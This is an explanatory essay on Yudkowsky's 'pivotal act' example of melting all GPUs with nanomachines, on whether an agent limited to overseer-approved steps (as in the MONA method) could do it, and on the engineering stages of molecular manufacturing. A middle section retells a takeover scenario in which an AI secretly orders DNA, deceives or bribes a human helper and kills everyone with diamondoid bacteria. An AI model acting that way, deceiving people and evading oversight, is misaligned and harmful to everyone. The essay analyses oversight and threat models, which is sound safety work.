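# Molecular nanotechnology as the example of a task too hard for AI limited to approved steps

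## What the claim says

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines would build products with atomic precision by placing molecules in chosen positions. Nobody has yet built a factory that works this way. The idea comes up often in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, where some writers use it as their standard example of a task that only a very powerful, and therefore very dangerous, AI could carry out.

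In the usual version, swarms of microscopic machines spread over the Earth and destroy every GPU, the type of processor that developers use to train and run most large AI models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the writer most closely associated with the example, uses it to gauge how capable an AI would have to be for its owners to be able to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. He does not recommend destroying the GPUs.

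That estimate matters for safety proposals in which an AI may take only steps that a human overseer would approve. If the argument from nanotechnology is right, an AI restricted this way would be harmless, but it could not design the machines or do anything else of comparable power. Some less careful developer would still go on to build the AI that kills everyone.

### The terms

"Pivotal act" has a broad sense and a narrow one. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), gives the broad sense, an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers had earlier used "pivotal" for catastrophes too, but by late 2021 they had restricted it to good events that decisively change the situation. The argument about nanotechnology depends only on the narrow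 sense, in which a pivotal act is an action, taken with the help of advanced AI, that durably prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

Many great achievements are not pivotal in either sense. Arbital's examples include curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market, all of which would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Arbital compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligent systems. Red aces are good and black aces are fatal. A card that slows the dealing by one per cent changes nothing important, but a card that raises the share of red among the remaining aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal.

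Arbital insists on this strict definition because people who want their own work to matter are tempted to stretch the term. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the same problem, the term spread quickly after transcripts of Yudkowsky's 2021 debates came out, and most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. Loose usage affects the argument because, if any useful contribution to AI safety were a pivotal act, weak and harmless systems could perform many pivotal acts.

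An overseer is the person, or the people assisted by AI, who judges what an AI system proposes to do. Approval is that judgement when the overseer makes it in advance. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method that uses such approval, describes it as the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. The estimate must not depend on observing what the action led to. The paper allows overseers to reach it through prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects, and it allows AI systems to do the approving.

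An approval-bounded agent takes only steps its overseer would judge good beforehand. Approval-based training rewards an agent according to those judgements, but may not produce an approval-bounded agent. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method removes an incentive to pursue undesired multi-step strategies, but cannot guarantee that the agent will never follow one. The argument about nanotechnology concerns approval-bounded agents, however they were made.

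Molecular nanotechnology would build parts with every atom in its intended place. A machine would hold a reactive molecule at a chosen site, make the bond there, and repeat this at the next site until the part was complete. A nanosystem is a working machine, or set of machines, made of such parts. Most products now sold as nanotechnology get that name from the small size of the particles in them. Sunscreens contain tiny particles of zinc oxide or titanium dioxide, some television screens use light-emitting crystals a few nanometres across, and some plastics and battery electrodes contain carbon nanotubes. Chemists make these materials in bulk, without choosing where each atom goes, so these products are not evidence that nanosystems are possible.

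### The six premises

The argument breaks down into five assumptions and an inference from them:

1. Someone must stop others from building an AI that destroys the world.
2. No weak action will do it. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to help.
3. An action that would do it is roughly as hard as destroying all GPUs with nanomachines.
4. Such nanomachines are physically possible.
5. Designing them takes search and a model of the world, on a scale that an overseer could neither follow nor check.
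6. An agent confined to steps its overseer would approve therefore cannot do it.

Yudkowsky stated premises 2 to 5 in a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021 and again, more bluntly, in 2022. He also holds premise 1, as do many people who otherwise share little of his outlook. Premise 6, by contrast, combines his view of what the task demands with a separate literature on approval, most of which is not about nanotechnology.

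The demand that someone stop the others comes from a worry about time. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected that, even if politics went well, only a few developers would have artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and work across most fields as people do, for three months to two years before too many had it. The following year he argued that an agreement among the large developers to hold back would only cause a delay, since GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms.

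Some critics accept the goal but dispute the means. *Pivotal act intentions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the belief that a single team with a safe AI should forcibly shut down all rival projects, and argues that the belief damages institutions that adopt it. A companion piece, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes reaching the same result through a process spread over many actors. It concedes that this is usually harder than a single act, but calls it safer and more practical than relying on one institution. This criticism doesn't undermine Premise 1, because the "someone" could be a coalition of governments and companies. It does weaken Premise 2, because a coalition might succeed through many moderate steps, none of them overwhelming.

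Yudkowsky's argument against weak actions is a dilemma. If people already knew how to prevent every dangerous AI, they could start now, without better AI. They evidently cannot, in part because their opponents are about as capable as they are. So the AI must contribute something people could not have worked out themselves, and a system able to do that is no longer safe merely because it is weak. Arbital's extreme example of a weak system is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is safe but prevents nothing. Its more serious example is an AI sealed off so thoroughly that it can only prove theorems chosen in advance, with a machine that verifies each proof and then discards it. That system might also be safe, but nobody has thought of a theorem that would save the world if people knew it was true.

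The dilemma leaves out the possibility that an AI might add speed and quantity instead of ideas beyond human reach. Such an AI could do in a month what ten thousand competent people would do in a decade, with every piece of the work intelligible to them. Ngo's suggestions in 2021 were partly of this sort. He proposed using AI to speed up alignment research, or to monitor all the projects that might build a dangerous system. Yudkowsky replied that alignment research would need a more dangerous kind of AI than nanotechnology would, and that monitoring was either politically impossible or too leaky to work. The dilemma by itself does not establish these judgements about research and geopolitics.

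The GPU-destroying machines in premise 3 are meant as a measure of difficulty. Yudkowsky calls them a mild overestimate of what the real task would require, and says he has an easier act in mind, which he does not name. Other proposals also rely on nanotechnology. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI that its makers have barred from modelling human minds in detail still builds a device that scans human brains. Its operators then run copies of fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives the copies about 190 years to work on alignment in one week.

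It is less clear than the word "overestimate" suggests that destroying GPUs would be enough. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a forum post written after the release of GPT-5, asks what would stop people from building new ones, and argues that the example focuses on hardware at the expense of people and power. Yudkowsky's fuller version partly answers this objection, because the nanomachines also prevent anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU. That makes the task harder, and closer to permanent policing than to a single strike.

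Yudkowsky relies on earlier analysis for the claim that the machines are physically possible. In his view, this analysis already establishes a lower bound on what nanotechnology could do. The engineer K. Eric Drexler did the best-known work of this kind. Chemists and physicists would have to judge the evidence, which doesn't depend on any facts about AI.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. "Search" here means generating many possible designs or plans, predicting what each would do, and keeping the best. The predictions come from a world model, the system's internal representation of how its surroundings work. For a nanomachine in a sealed chamber, that model might need to cover little beyond chemistry. A machine that seeks out GPUs in the open air would have to cope with weather and bacteria and tell a GPU from a pacemaker. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, summarises his position as the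 view that every pivotal act likely to work needs a powerful process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output".

Yudkowsky concludes from this that people cannot use their own knowledge to trace the results of a plan they could not have made, because the plan depends on facts they do not know. He says an AI whose actions a person could fully understand beforehand would be much weaker than humans in that field.

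That conclusion contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. Following the AI's search means understanding why it considered one design and dropped another. Checking the result means establishing that the finished design does what it should and nothing else. In mathematics, for example, a computer can verify a formal proof line by line even if no human understands how anyone found it. Yudkowsky grants this, and told Ngo that he would turn to that line of research at once if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world. But he holds that no known pivotal act has this form, and that the effects of a nanosystem released into the world are nothing like the lines of a proof.

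The closest match to premise 6 in the literature on approval is a drawback that Farquhar and colleagues describe in their own method. An agent trained on approval will not learn strategies that nobody understands, whether they are harmful or excellent. If a good nanosystem design is an excellent strategy that nobody understands, the conclusion seems to follow. But the same paper says that such agents could have strongly superhuman capabilities, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that approval keeps an agent at its overseer's level. The paper describes a possible loss of performance on some tasks and does not claim that this loss would rule out every pivotal act.

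The link between premises 3 and 6 is also weak, because premise 3 equates tasks by difficulty, while premise 6 depends on whether an overseer can judge the steps. A task such as building a jet airliner can be enormously difficult because it is long, expensive and full of parts that must fit together, even if a competent engineer could understand every step. Another can be difficult because the crucial step looks like a mistake to everyone except the system that found it. An approval-bounded agent might manage the airliner and fail at the other task, even if both took the same amount of intelligence. The argument therefore has to show that nanosystem design is not only hard but also involves crucial steps an overseer couldn't judge, and that the same is true of every alternative pivotal act.

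### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing over the example tend to shift between three questions: whether the machine is possible, whether an AI could design it, and whether people could approve the design work. Protein folding is a real case in which the corresponding questions were separate. Proteins are chains that fold into particular shapes, and since every living cell contains them, no one doubted that the shapes were possible. It was less clear whether a computer could predict a shape from the sequence of the chain. Yudkowsky recalls critics in 2008 who doubted that even a superintelligence could do so. Then AlphaFold 2, a system from DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy. Biologists could not follow the computation inside it, but they could compare its predictions with structures that laboratories had already measured.

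AlphaFold's success at protein folding is weaker evidence about nanosystems than it may seem. When Ngo asked how the two problems differed, Yudkowsky answered that if building nanomachines involved no challenges different in kind from protein folding, people might safely do it with a successor to AlphaFold, but he did not think they could. AlphaFold learned from a large collection of known protein structures, and there is no such collection of working nanosystems to learn from or to compare a new design against.

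Showing that the machines are physically possible would not settle the rest of the claim. A stable arrangement of atoms may exist that no AI can find without years of laboratory trials, because the AI's world model is wrong in some detail that only an experiment would reveal. If the machines turn out to be impossible, premise 4 and the GPU example both fail, though someone could propose another task and ask again whether an overseer could approve the steps.

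Whether an overseer would approve a step also depends on what counts as approval. She might insist on understanding the reason for each step, or she might accept a step because it passed a test or because a second AI that she trusts found no fault with it. If she has to understand each step, an approval-bounded agent could do little that she did not already understand, and premise 6 looks plausible. The agent could go a good deal further under the looser rule, but each approval would be only as reliable as the test or the AI behind it.

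## Why destroying all GPUs became the standard example

The GPU example combines two older ideas. In the 1980s Drexler popularised the idea that engineers would learn to build machines that handle single molecules. By 2006 Yudkowsky had written that an AI far more intelligent than people might obtain such machines in about a week. In those early versions, nanotechnology illustrated how fast an AI could gain power over the physical world. The sentence about GPUs that people now quote comes from a conversation in September 2021.

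### From proteins to nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler divided technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from chipped flint to silicon chips, moves atoms in huge numbers at once. Molecular technology would handle individual atoms and molecules with precision. Drexler thought living cells already proved that molecular machines could exist. The ribosome, for instance, is made of protein and RNA, and it reads a genetic message and builds the matching protein, so a molecular machine can evidently follow a program to build a complex molecule.

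Drexler's route to nanotechnology began with proteins. Laboratories could already write DNA in a chosen sequence and get cells to make the protein it encoded. But biochemists didn't know how to choose a sequence that would fold into the shape they wanted, because the forces that fold a protein are weak and a chain might fold in an astronomical number of ways. Most biochemists were trying to predict how natural proteins fold, which is hard because those proteins didn't evolve to be predictable. Drexler thought engineers could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing sequences that fold predictably. He expected biochemists to use proteins as motors and bearings, and then to build robot arms from them that could handle single molecules.

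In Drexler's account, then, people could already make any protein they could design, and design was the obstacle. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a chapter written for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), gave the design work to an AI. The AI in this scenario solves protein folding well enough to write DNA whose proteins do particular jobs. A courier delivers the ordered molecules, which form an extremely primitive nanosystem. The AI uses that to build a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week after the AI solved the folding problem. He presented the plan as the best he could think of, and noted that a mind running a million times faster than his would have 19,500 years of thinking time in that week to improve on it.

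A later version of the story adds the intermediate steps. The AI emails DNA sequences to online laboratories and gets back proteins, which combine into something like an artificial ribosome controlled by sound. The AI uses it to make a second generation of machines, then a third, and finally machines of diamondoid, a stiff, densely bonded carbon material resembling diamond. Yudkowsky added that an AI in this position would have no use for money, since it could arrange atoms into whatever structures it wanted.

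*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* dates Arbital's entry on pivotal acts to 2015, although its author heard people discuss the idea only from 2020. The entry's list of examples does not include GPUs. It does include nanotechnology, which counts as pivotal if it gives an AI's operators a direct route to another act on the list, such as greatly raising human intelligence or preventing hostile superintelligences from arising. Alignment writers singled out nanotechnology as the tool because its machines would complete each mechanical operation very quickly, and because atoms are a practically unlimited stock of identical, perfectly made parts. Ordinary factories that could build more factories might also work, if their owners had a long enough head start.

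### The two strawberries

Drexler's first chapter opens by remarking that atoms make up soil, air and water in one arrangement and ripe strawberries in another. Yudkowsky's other stock task also involves strawberries, perhaps by coincidence. An early, simple version dates from 2016, when Yudkowsky used the request "give me a strawberry" in *Goal-concept identification* to isolate the problem of telling an AI what one wants. The AI has to understand that a plastic strawberry won't do. He deliberately left aside whether it might mug somebody to get a real one.

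The better-known version is far harder. An AI must place on a particular plate "two strawberries identical down to the cellular but not molecular level", and then do nothing else. Nobody can copy a strawberry cell by cell today, so an AI that could would have to be very capable. If it made the strawberries as instructed, its makers would have shown that they could direct it. If it then stopped, they would have some reason to call it corrigible, meaning that it accepts limits and correction from the people in charge of it. The task requires roughly the same kind of power as the GPU example but avoids the politics, since nobody has a stake in the strawberries.

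Critics have found the last condition hard to interpret. The AI has to get the atoms from somewhere and would presumably have to invent new technology, so it is unclear what "nothing else" rules out. An AI that cared about people might also fail the test because it would be unwilling to let people die when it could help them. In that case the strawberry task could be harder than anything humanity needs from its first powerful AI.

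Another doubt is about why the task is hard. One commenter sketched a way to do it with ordinary biology. Researchers would cut a strawberry's genome to the minimum, grow the fruit without a parent plant under constant conditions, and adjust the procedure until it gave the same result every time. They would probably need to use light to steer the growth of parts of each cell, because small early differences would otherwise grow into large ones. The commenter guessed that this might take a thousand people a hundred years, and expected the plan to fail and the researchers to find better ones as they went. On this view, the task is hard because it requires learning millions of small facts about strawberries, and no single step needs an insight beyond human reach.

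That matters for an approval-bounded agent because its overseer could judge each of those experiments in advance, as an engineer could follow the building of an airliner. But the slow route would take a century, and Yudkowsky allows the first developers between three months and two years. It would help only if AI could shorten the work enormously, and experiments on growing fruit may be hard to speed up.

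### The conversation with Ngo

On 5 September 2021 Yudkowsky and Ngo began a long debate by text message, moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI. Ngo asked what kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky described the need for a pivotal act and added that no act powerful enough was inside the Overton window, the range of proposals considered acceptable in public debate. He said he usually got around this by naming an act with the right amount of power that he did not intend anyone to carry out: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs."

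Nearly every word in that sentence adds to the difficulty. Drexler had warned in *Engines of Creation* about runaway self-replicating machines, which became known as "grey goo", but by 2004 he was arguing that factories could produce goods on a large scale without self-replication, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news report on his paper. A factory can stay in one place, but the machines in Yudkowsky's example have to reach GPUs all over the Earth, and copying themselves is the obvious way to get enough of them there. "Open-air" means they would operate among bacteria, people and power lines. The "(only)" is the hardest requirement, because machines that can melt a GPU can also melt other things.

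The transcript appeared on 15 November 2021, according to LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* index page. One reader soon suggested dropping a nuclear weapon on every semiconductor factory instead of destroying all GPUs. Yudkowsky did not count this as pivotal, because within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let the old GPUs run a dangerous AI. The reader replied that if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten extra years would mean five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Whether such a delay is enough depends on how fast alignment research could go, which the GPU example does not help to estimate.

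Others doubted that melting GPUs would be enough. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and chip designers could study how the nanomachines identify targets and build a chip that the nanomachines would miss. Someone would also have to specify what counts as a computer and what to do about a computation spread over thousands of small ones. One reply to some of these points was that whoever controlled the nanomachines could take further steps. That may be true, but it turns the example into a continuing contest with the world's engineers.

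The blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed the debate and reproduced Yudkowsky's opening argument, which spread the argument beyond the forum where it first appeared. The example was easy to repeat, and a critic of the whole approach suggested that this was part of its appeal, since a specific story about nanobots is much tidier than the problem of making AI development safe.

### What the example was for

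Yudkowsky's fullest account of the choice is in a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, published in June 2022. In the fifth point, he argues that building only weak AI is not enough. A sponge is very safe, he says, but building one does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In the sixth, he says that "some single very large thing" is needed instead, with burning all GPUs as the usual example. He calls this example a "mild overestimate" of both the power required and the machine cognition behind it. In the seventh, he denies that any pivotal weak act exists. Releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to give people scientifically literate arguments would be "cool", he says, but some other developer would still destroy the world.

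Yudkowsky uses the example to test other people's safety proposals, asking how each would help to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. In his experience, many clever-sounding ideas fail this test because the system they describe can't do anything so powerful or, if it can, would not be easy to align. But he has not named the easier act he has in mind, so other people cannot tell how far the example overshoots what is needed. If that act is only slightly easier, the test rejects roughly the right proposals, whereas if it is much easier, the test could reject an AI that could never melt the world's GPUs but could still do enough.

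The overestimate also serves a political purpose. All known pivotal acts are outside the Overton window, and Yudkowsky expects them to stay there, so any realistic example would start an argument about whether he was proposing it. When somebody objects to burning all GPUs, he can truthfully say he doesn't advocate it. He points out that this answer depends on the overestimate, because if burning GPUs were the easiest act that would work, it would be the correct thing to do, and he could no longer deny that he meant it.

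In 2021 he told Ngo that the machines would need "tons and tons of alignment work" and that "we should do some other thing instead". In the discussion that followed he called the act unrealistic, "which is why I talk about it", and in 2022 he described it as needlessly difficult to align. Each time he explained that the machines would have to find every GPU in an extremely complicated open environment without doing other damage. He also could not describe a believable way for anyone to get into a position to do it. He could not imagine the owners of any large AI laboratory, or their governments, knowingly going along with a deliberate pivotal act, and his best suggestion was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore.

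These disclaimers weaken the example as a measure of design difficulty. Much of the GPU task's difficulty comes after the design stage, when machines released into the world have to distinguish GPUs from other objects. An easier pivotal act might still need nanotechnology but avoid that problem, so the difficulty of melting GPUs is a poor guide to how much an overseer would have to understand.

Nanotechnology also appealed as an example because an AI could perhaps design nanosystems while thinking mostly about matter. That gives its makers some hope of keeping it ignorant of subjects that would help it manipulate them or improve itself. An AI that did alignment research would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which is why Yudkowsky thought it would be more dangerous, though he still called nanosystems lethally dangerous. One reader objected that the technologies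 a pivotal act really needs might be impossible to design without thinking about minds.

### The same machines as a threat

Nanotechnology also appears in the second point of the 2022 list, as the way an AI kills everyone. The story begins like the one from 2006. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a firm that sends back proteins, and bribes or persuades somebody to mix them in a beaker. The mixture forms a small first factory, which builds machines called "diamondoid bacteria" that get their energy from sunlight and their materials from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They ride the jet stream around the world, enter people's bloodstreams, hide, and then strike everyone at the same moment.

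Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as his example because he thinks earlier analysis of it already shows that an intelligent enough system could overpower humanity. He treats it as a lower bound, since a smarter AI might find a better method. When a reader asked why he was confident that such machines were possible, he replied that the combination of biology, physics and advance design work gave "pretty darned high confidence". He said that machines held together by strong chemical bonds would be to bacteria "as airplanes to birds".

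A lower bound on what nanotechnology can do may be enough to show that it could kill everyone, but not that it could destroy all GPUs. Machines built to kill people need to find human beings, who are everywhere, and it doesn't matter what else they damage, while machines built to destroy GPUs must find particular manufactured objects and leave everything else alone. Another commenter similarly said that "blind" grey goo seemed trivially possible, but that goo that hunts for computer processors might be a different and less obviously solvable challenge, since bacteria offer no example of it. The reader who had asked about Yudkowsky's confidence also treated the two uses differently. When nanotechnology illustrates what a superintelligence might do to people, it can stand in for any technology of similar power, so it hardly matters whether nanotechnology itself works, but a plan for a limited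 AI requires it to work as described.

Yudkowsky thinks any AI able to carry out the rescue could also carry out the killing. The third point of his list groups together two kinds of AI: one that is smart enough to build a nanosystem and has permission to do so, and one that lacks permission but can get onto the internet and pay a human to assemble the ingredients. He considers both dangerous enough that their makers must get alignment right on the first attempt. The GPU-burner is an AI of the first kind.

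The word "pivotal" also used to encourage confusion, because it covered catastrophes. Arbital's original list included both an AI that takes over the universe and helpful uses of nanotechnology. On 16 November 2021, the day after the transcript came out, an editor separated them with Yudkowsky's agreement. The editor explained that questions such as how hard the easiest pivotal act is have very different answers depending on whether destroying the world counts, because destroying it seems much easier than saving it.

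Readers still mix up the parts of the example. A forum user who posted *Is this a weak pivotal act* called nanobots that eat GPUs the "prototypical example" of a strong pivotal act, and asked whether nanobots that ate only evil AIs would be a weak one. The user wondered whether "weak" meant passive, or legal. Yudkowsky uses it to describe the AI that performs the act, which must not be capable enough to be dangerous even if its makers got its goals wrong. Nanobots that could recognise an evil AI would probably take more intelligence to design than nanobots that melt every GPU, so the act would be no weaker, however little it harmed bystanders.

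Other people reject the whole case for AI risk because they find Yudkowsky's claims about nanotechnology fantastic. If diamondoid bacteria are impossible, his 2022 story fails as he tells it, though an AI might still be able to kill people by other means. The AI in that story writes to laboratories in secret and deceives the person with the beaker, and no overseer examines any of its steps. Even if that would work, it is unclear whether an AI could succeed by proposing the same designs to an overseer and waiting for her approval at each stage.

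## What building such machines would involve

An overseer can approve the work one stage at a time only if it divides into stages. Published design studies of molecular manufacturing divide it in broadly similar ways, starting from proteins, DNA or a microscope tip and ending with a factory that makes finished products. Yudkowsky's example needs two more stages, because the products must leave the factory, destroy the world's GPUs and stop people from replacing them. The table follows the design studies up to mass production, and Yudkowsky's description of the task after that.

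| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the designers must know | What feedback they get | What an overseer could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered proteins or DNA structures | A chosen DNA sequence; cells or cell extracts | Molecules that fold or stick together into planned shapes | How a sequence determines a shape, and which surfaces bind | Measured shapes to set against the predicted ones | The sequence, the prediction and the measurement |
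| First positioning tools | Engineered molecules or a microscope tip; reactive molecules; control signals | A few bonds at chosen sites, made slowly | How much the tool wobbles, and which reactions happen at its tip | Images or chemical analysis of single products | Each programmed movement and its result |
| Stiffer materials | The early tools; simple carbon compounds; a vacuum or inert fluid | Small diamondoid parts, such as bearings and gears | Every reaction needed, its side reactions, and how to recharge the tool | Success or failure of each reaction | The list of reactions, the simulations and sample parts |
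| General assembler | Stiff parts; feedstock; power; instructions | A machine that can make its own parts and much else | Friction, heat, wear and error rates in a machine of millions of atoms | Whether it runs, though the cause of a fault may be hard to see | Plans, test runs in a sealed chamber, and the instructions sent to it |
| Mass production | Hydrocarbons; electricity; cooling; instructions | Products in visible quantities | How to move parts, remove heat and work around broken lines | Defect rates over very large numbers | Samples of each batch, and everything entering or leaving |
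| Operation in the open world | Finished devices; energy and perhaps raw materials from the surroundings | Destroyed GPUs, with nothing else damaged | How to recognise a GPU anywhere, among weather, microbes and hostile people | Small trials, then the real result after release | The recognition rule and the trials, but not the full release in advance |
| Preventing new GPUs | Fresh devices or surviving old ones; news of chipmaking | No new networked GPUs for years | What people will invent to get around the machines | Little, since successful evasion leaves no sign | Each change to the rule, but not evasions that nobody has thought of |

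### From proteins to a factory

Cells supply the first factory, the ribosome, which makes proteins that can then shape other materials. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of bone, a hard mineral that ribosomes don't make directly but proteins guide into place. Designers at this stage can order a molecule, measure its shape and see how far off the prediction was, but they have to wait for the molecule to be made. One forum commenter recalled that Pfizer had aimed to cut the time for a batch of its COVID-19 vaccine from 15 weeks to 8, and that single suppliers controlled some of the steps. A laboratory that needs only a trace of protein for a test could work faster than a vaccine maker.

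Proteins and DNA strands can also assemble themselves by drifting in water until matching surfaces stick. *What is a Nanofactory?*, by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers that grew out of work by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes a 2006 review by the US National Research Council on the limits of this method. The reviewers thought it would work for simple materials and devices, but probably not for complex objects in large quantities, because the chance of an error rises with the number of parts.

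Building such machines would require a tool that puts molecules where its operators want them. Researchers have not settled on one. At a 2023 workshop held by the Foresight Institute (2023), a non-profit that Drexler founded, a group shortlisted several candidates, including a molecular 3D printer, a molecular "breadboard", and assembly with a scanning probe microscope, which can move single atoms with a very sharp tip. The choice would affect how an overseer could check the work. A microscope is slow, but its operators can look at each result before making the next move. A tool that works in solution might make billions of copies of a product at once, so chemists would have to judge them from samples.

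Early tools made of protein would be soft. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the carbon–carbon bond has a strength of about half an attojoule, while the forces that fold a protein are at least ten times weaker and possibly hundreds or thousands of times weaker. A soft arm bends and trembles, so it places molecules less precisely than a stiff one. Designers would therefore use the soft tools to make somewhat stiffer ones, then use those to make better ones. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an article published at Dartmouth College, attributes this account of tools building better tools to Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology.

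That sequence is meant to end with diamondoid, which needs mechanosynthesis (making bonds by holding reactive molecules in place). After each step the tool withdraws to pick up a fresh load. In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration finished a three-year computer study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tool tips that in theory could build diamond, graphene and the tools themselves. It also calculated the plausible unwanted reactions. The collaboration hopes to skip proteins and start directly with diamond under a microscope. An overseer with a chemist's help could work through the 65 sequences, but she would learn little from them about how a machine made by millions of such reactions would run.

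A general assembler is a machine that can use such reactions to make a wide range of products, including its own parts. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, stress that it must be made of materials it can handle. A semiconductor plant cannot make another semiconductor plant, which is one reason each generation of plants costs more than the last. An assembler that could make more assemblers would avoid this problem, and its products would be about as cheap as the assemblers.

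Even a simple assembler would contain a great many atoms. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, puts the robot arm in Drexler's design at four million, not counting its base or gripper. He compares a minimal system of one arm and a receiver for instructions with a complex one of about a hundred molecular mills. The mills are assembly lines for gears, shafts, bearings and other parts. The minimal system is easier to build and understand, but the mills can specialise.

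With so many atoms, the error rate matters a great deal. If a machine places *N* atoms one at a time, and each placement fails with probability *p*, the chance of a flawless product is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. At one error per million placements, about 2 per cent of four-million-atom arms would be flawless, compared with about 96 per cent at one error per hundred million. Designers could add spare parts and tolerate some flaws, but they would need to know roughly what *p* is to decide how many.

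The next step is to mass-produce the assembler. In one scheme that Freitas and Merkle describe, tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling their number until the surfaces are full. The arms need an outside supply of ready-made parts, power and control signals. Other designs pass small parts through larger and larger assembly lines. Freitas and Merkle trace a 2003 proposal of this kind by Phoenix to earlier ones by Drexler and Merkle. The Nanofactory Collaboration imagines a desktop machine supplied with natural gas, propane or acetylene. It would have millions of assembly lines running in parallel, with enough spares that one failure would not stop the rest.

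Self-copying factories are attractive because they could multiply quickly. Treder (2005) claims in *Nanobots Not Needed* that an advanced factory could duplicate itself in about an hour when instructed to. Thirty such doublings would turn one factory into about a billion in thirty hours, if material, power and cooling kept up. Large production runs would also help designers by revealing faults that occur once in a million products, which a single test would almost certainly miss.

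### Outside the chamber

Up to this point, everything happens in a vessel where the designers control the temperature, contents and instructions. If a part is bad, they lose some feedstock and can try again. Even with better chemistry, a swarm in the open air would face conditions nobody chose and people who may want it to fail, and its makers may be unable to undo a mistake.

Plans for diamond mechanosynthesis usually assume a near-perfect vacuum, so a diamondoid device that copied itself outdoors would also need a sealed chamber inside it and a way to bring in raw material without letting in oxygen, water or dust. Yudkowsky and Soares cite algae as evidence that a solar-powered factory a micron wide can copy itself in less than a day. But algae build with soft protein in water, so they don't show that a stiffer machine could do the same in dry air.

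If the machines worked, they would still have to find the GPUs, some of which would be much easier to find than others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, counts AI chips in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, so destroying every chip those three developers used would have left most of the world's AI computing power intact.

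The owners of most of the rest are publicly known. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies hold over 70 per cent of the total, and that Google alone holds about a quarter. The example refers to GPUs, but almost 4 million of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents are TPUs, which are processors of its own design and not GPUs. A machine that destroyed only GPUs would therefore miss most of the largest owner's computing power. The rule for recognising a target would have to cover TPUs, Amazon's and Huawei's chips, and future designs.

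The remainder is harder to locate. About 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that China could have obtained, including those that Chinese firms use remotely, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It expects that figure to be right within a factor of ten, but thinks it very unlikely to be much more accurate than that. Some of the chips that nanomachines would have to find have been deliberately hidden from customs officers.

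These counts also leave out ordinary computers. Epoch AI excludes gaming GPUs from its Nvidia figures, and Jon Peddie Research (2026), a market-research firm, counted 12.5 million desktop graphics boards shipped in the second quarter of 2026 alone. A gaming board is much weaker than a data-centre chip, but people can connect many of them. Yudkowsky's fuller version of the example forbids systems with more than one networked GPU, so the machines would have to deal with networked gaming GPUs too. Many phones and laptops have a graphics processor built into the main chip, and somebody would have to decide whether those count.

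Whether the devices leave other things alone therefore depends partly on how that is defined. A device that heats a GPU inside a car may damage the car, and a data centre that trains AI models may also run a hospital's records. Even devices that never hit the wrong target could cause this kind of harm. An overseer could judge the policy on such cases in advance, as governments weigh the side effects of a law, but she would also have to know that the devices apply the policy as she understood it.

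The machines must stop when their owners tell them to. In a tank, an operator can cut the power. Outdoors, a signal would have to reach devices inside walls and basements all over the world, and anyone who wanted to keep a GPU would have reason to forge it. Each device would therefore need a way to tell genuine orders from forged ones, which requires more parts and more computation. If the devices stop whenever they lose contact, a metal box around a GPU might be enough to protect it, but if they carry on without contact, the owners cannot be sure of stopping them. Here, making the machines better at resisting countermeasures also makes them harder to control, and laboratory tests could not settle which compromise is right.

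The machines would also be hard to test. The designers could try them in a sealed hall, in a mock town filled with computers and pacemakers, and then in one real building. But the hall test would not include the designers' opponents, and an outdoor trial of self-copying machines might accidentally become the full release.

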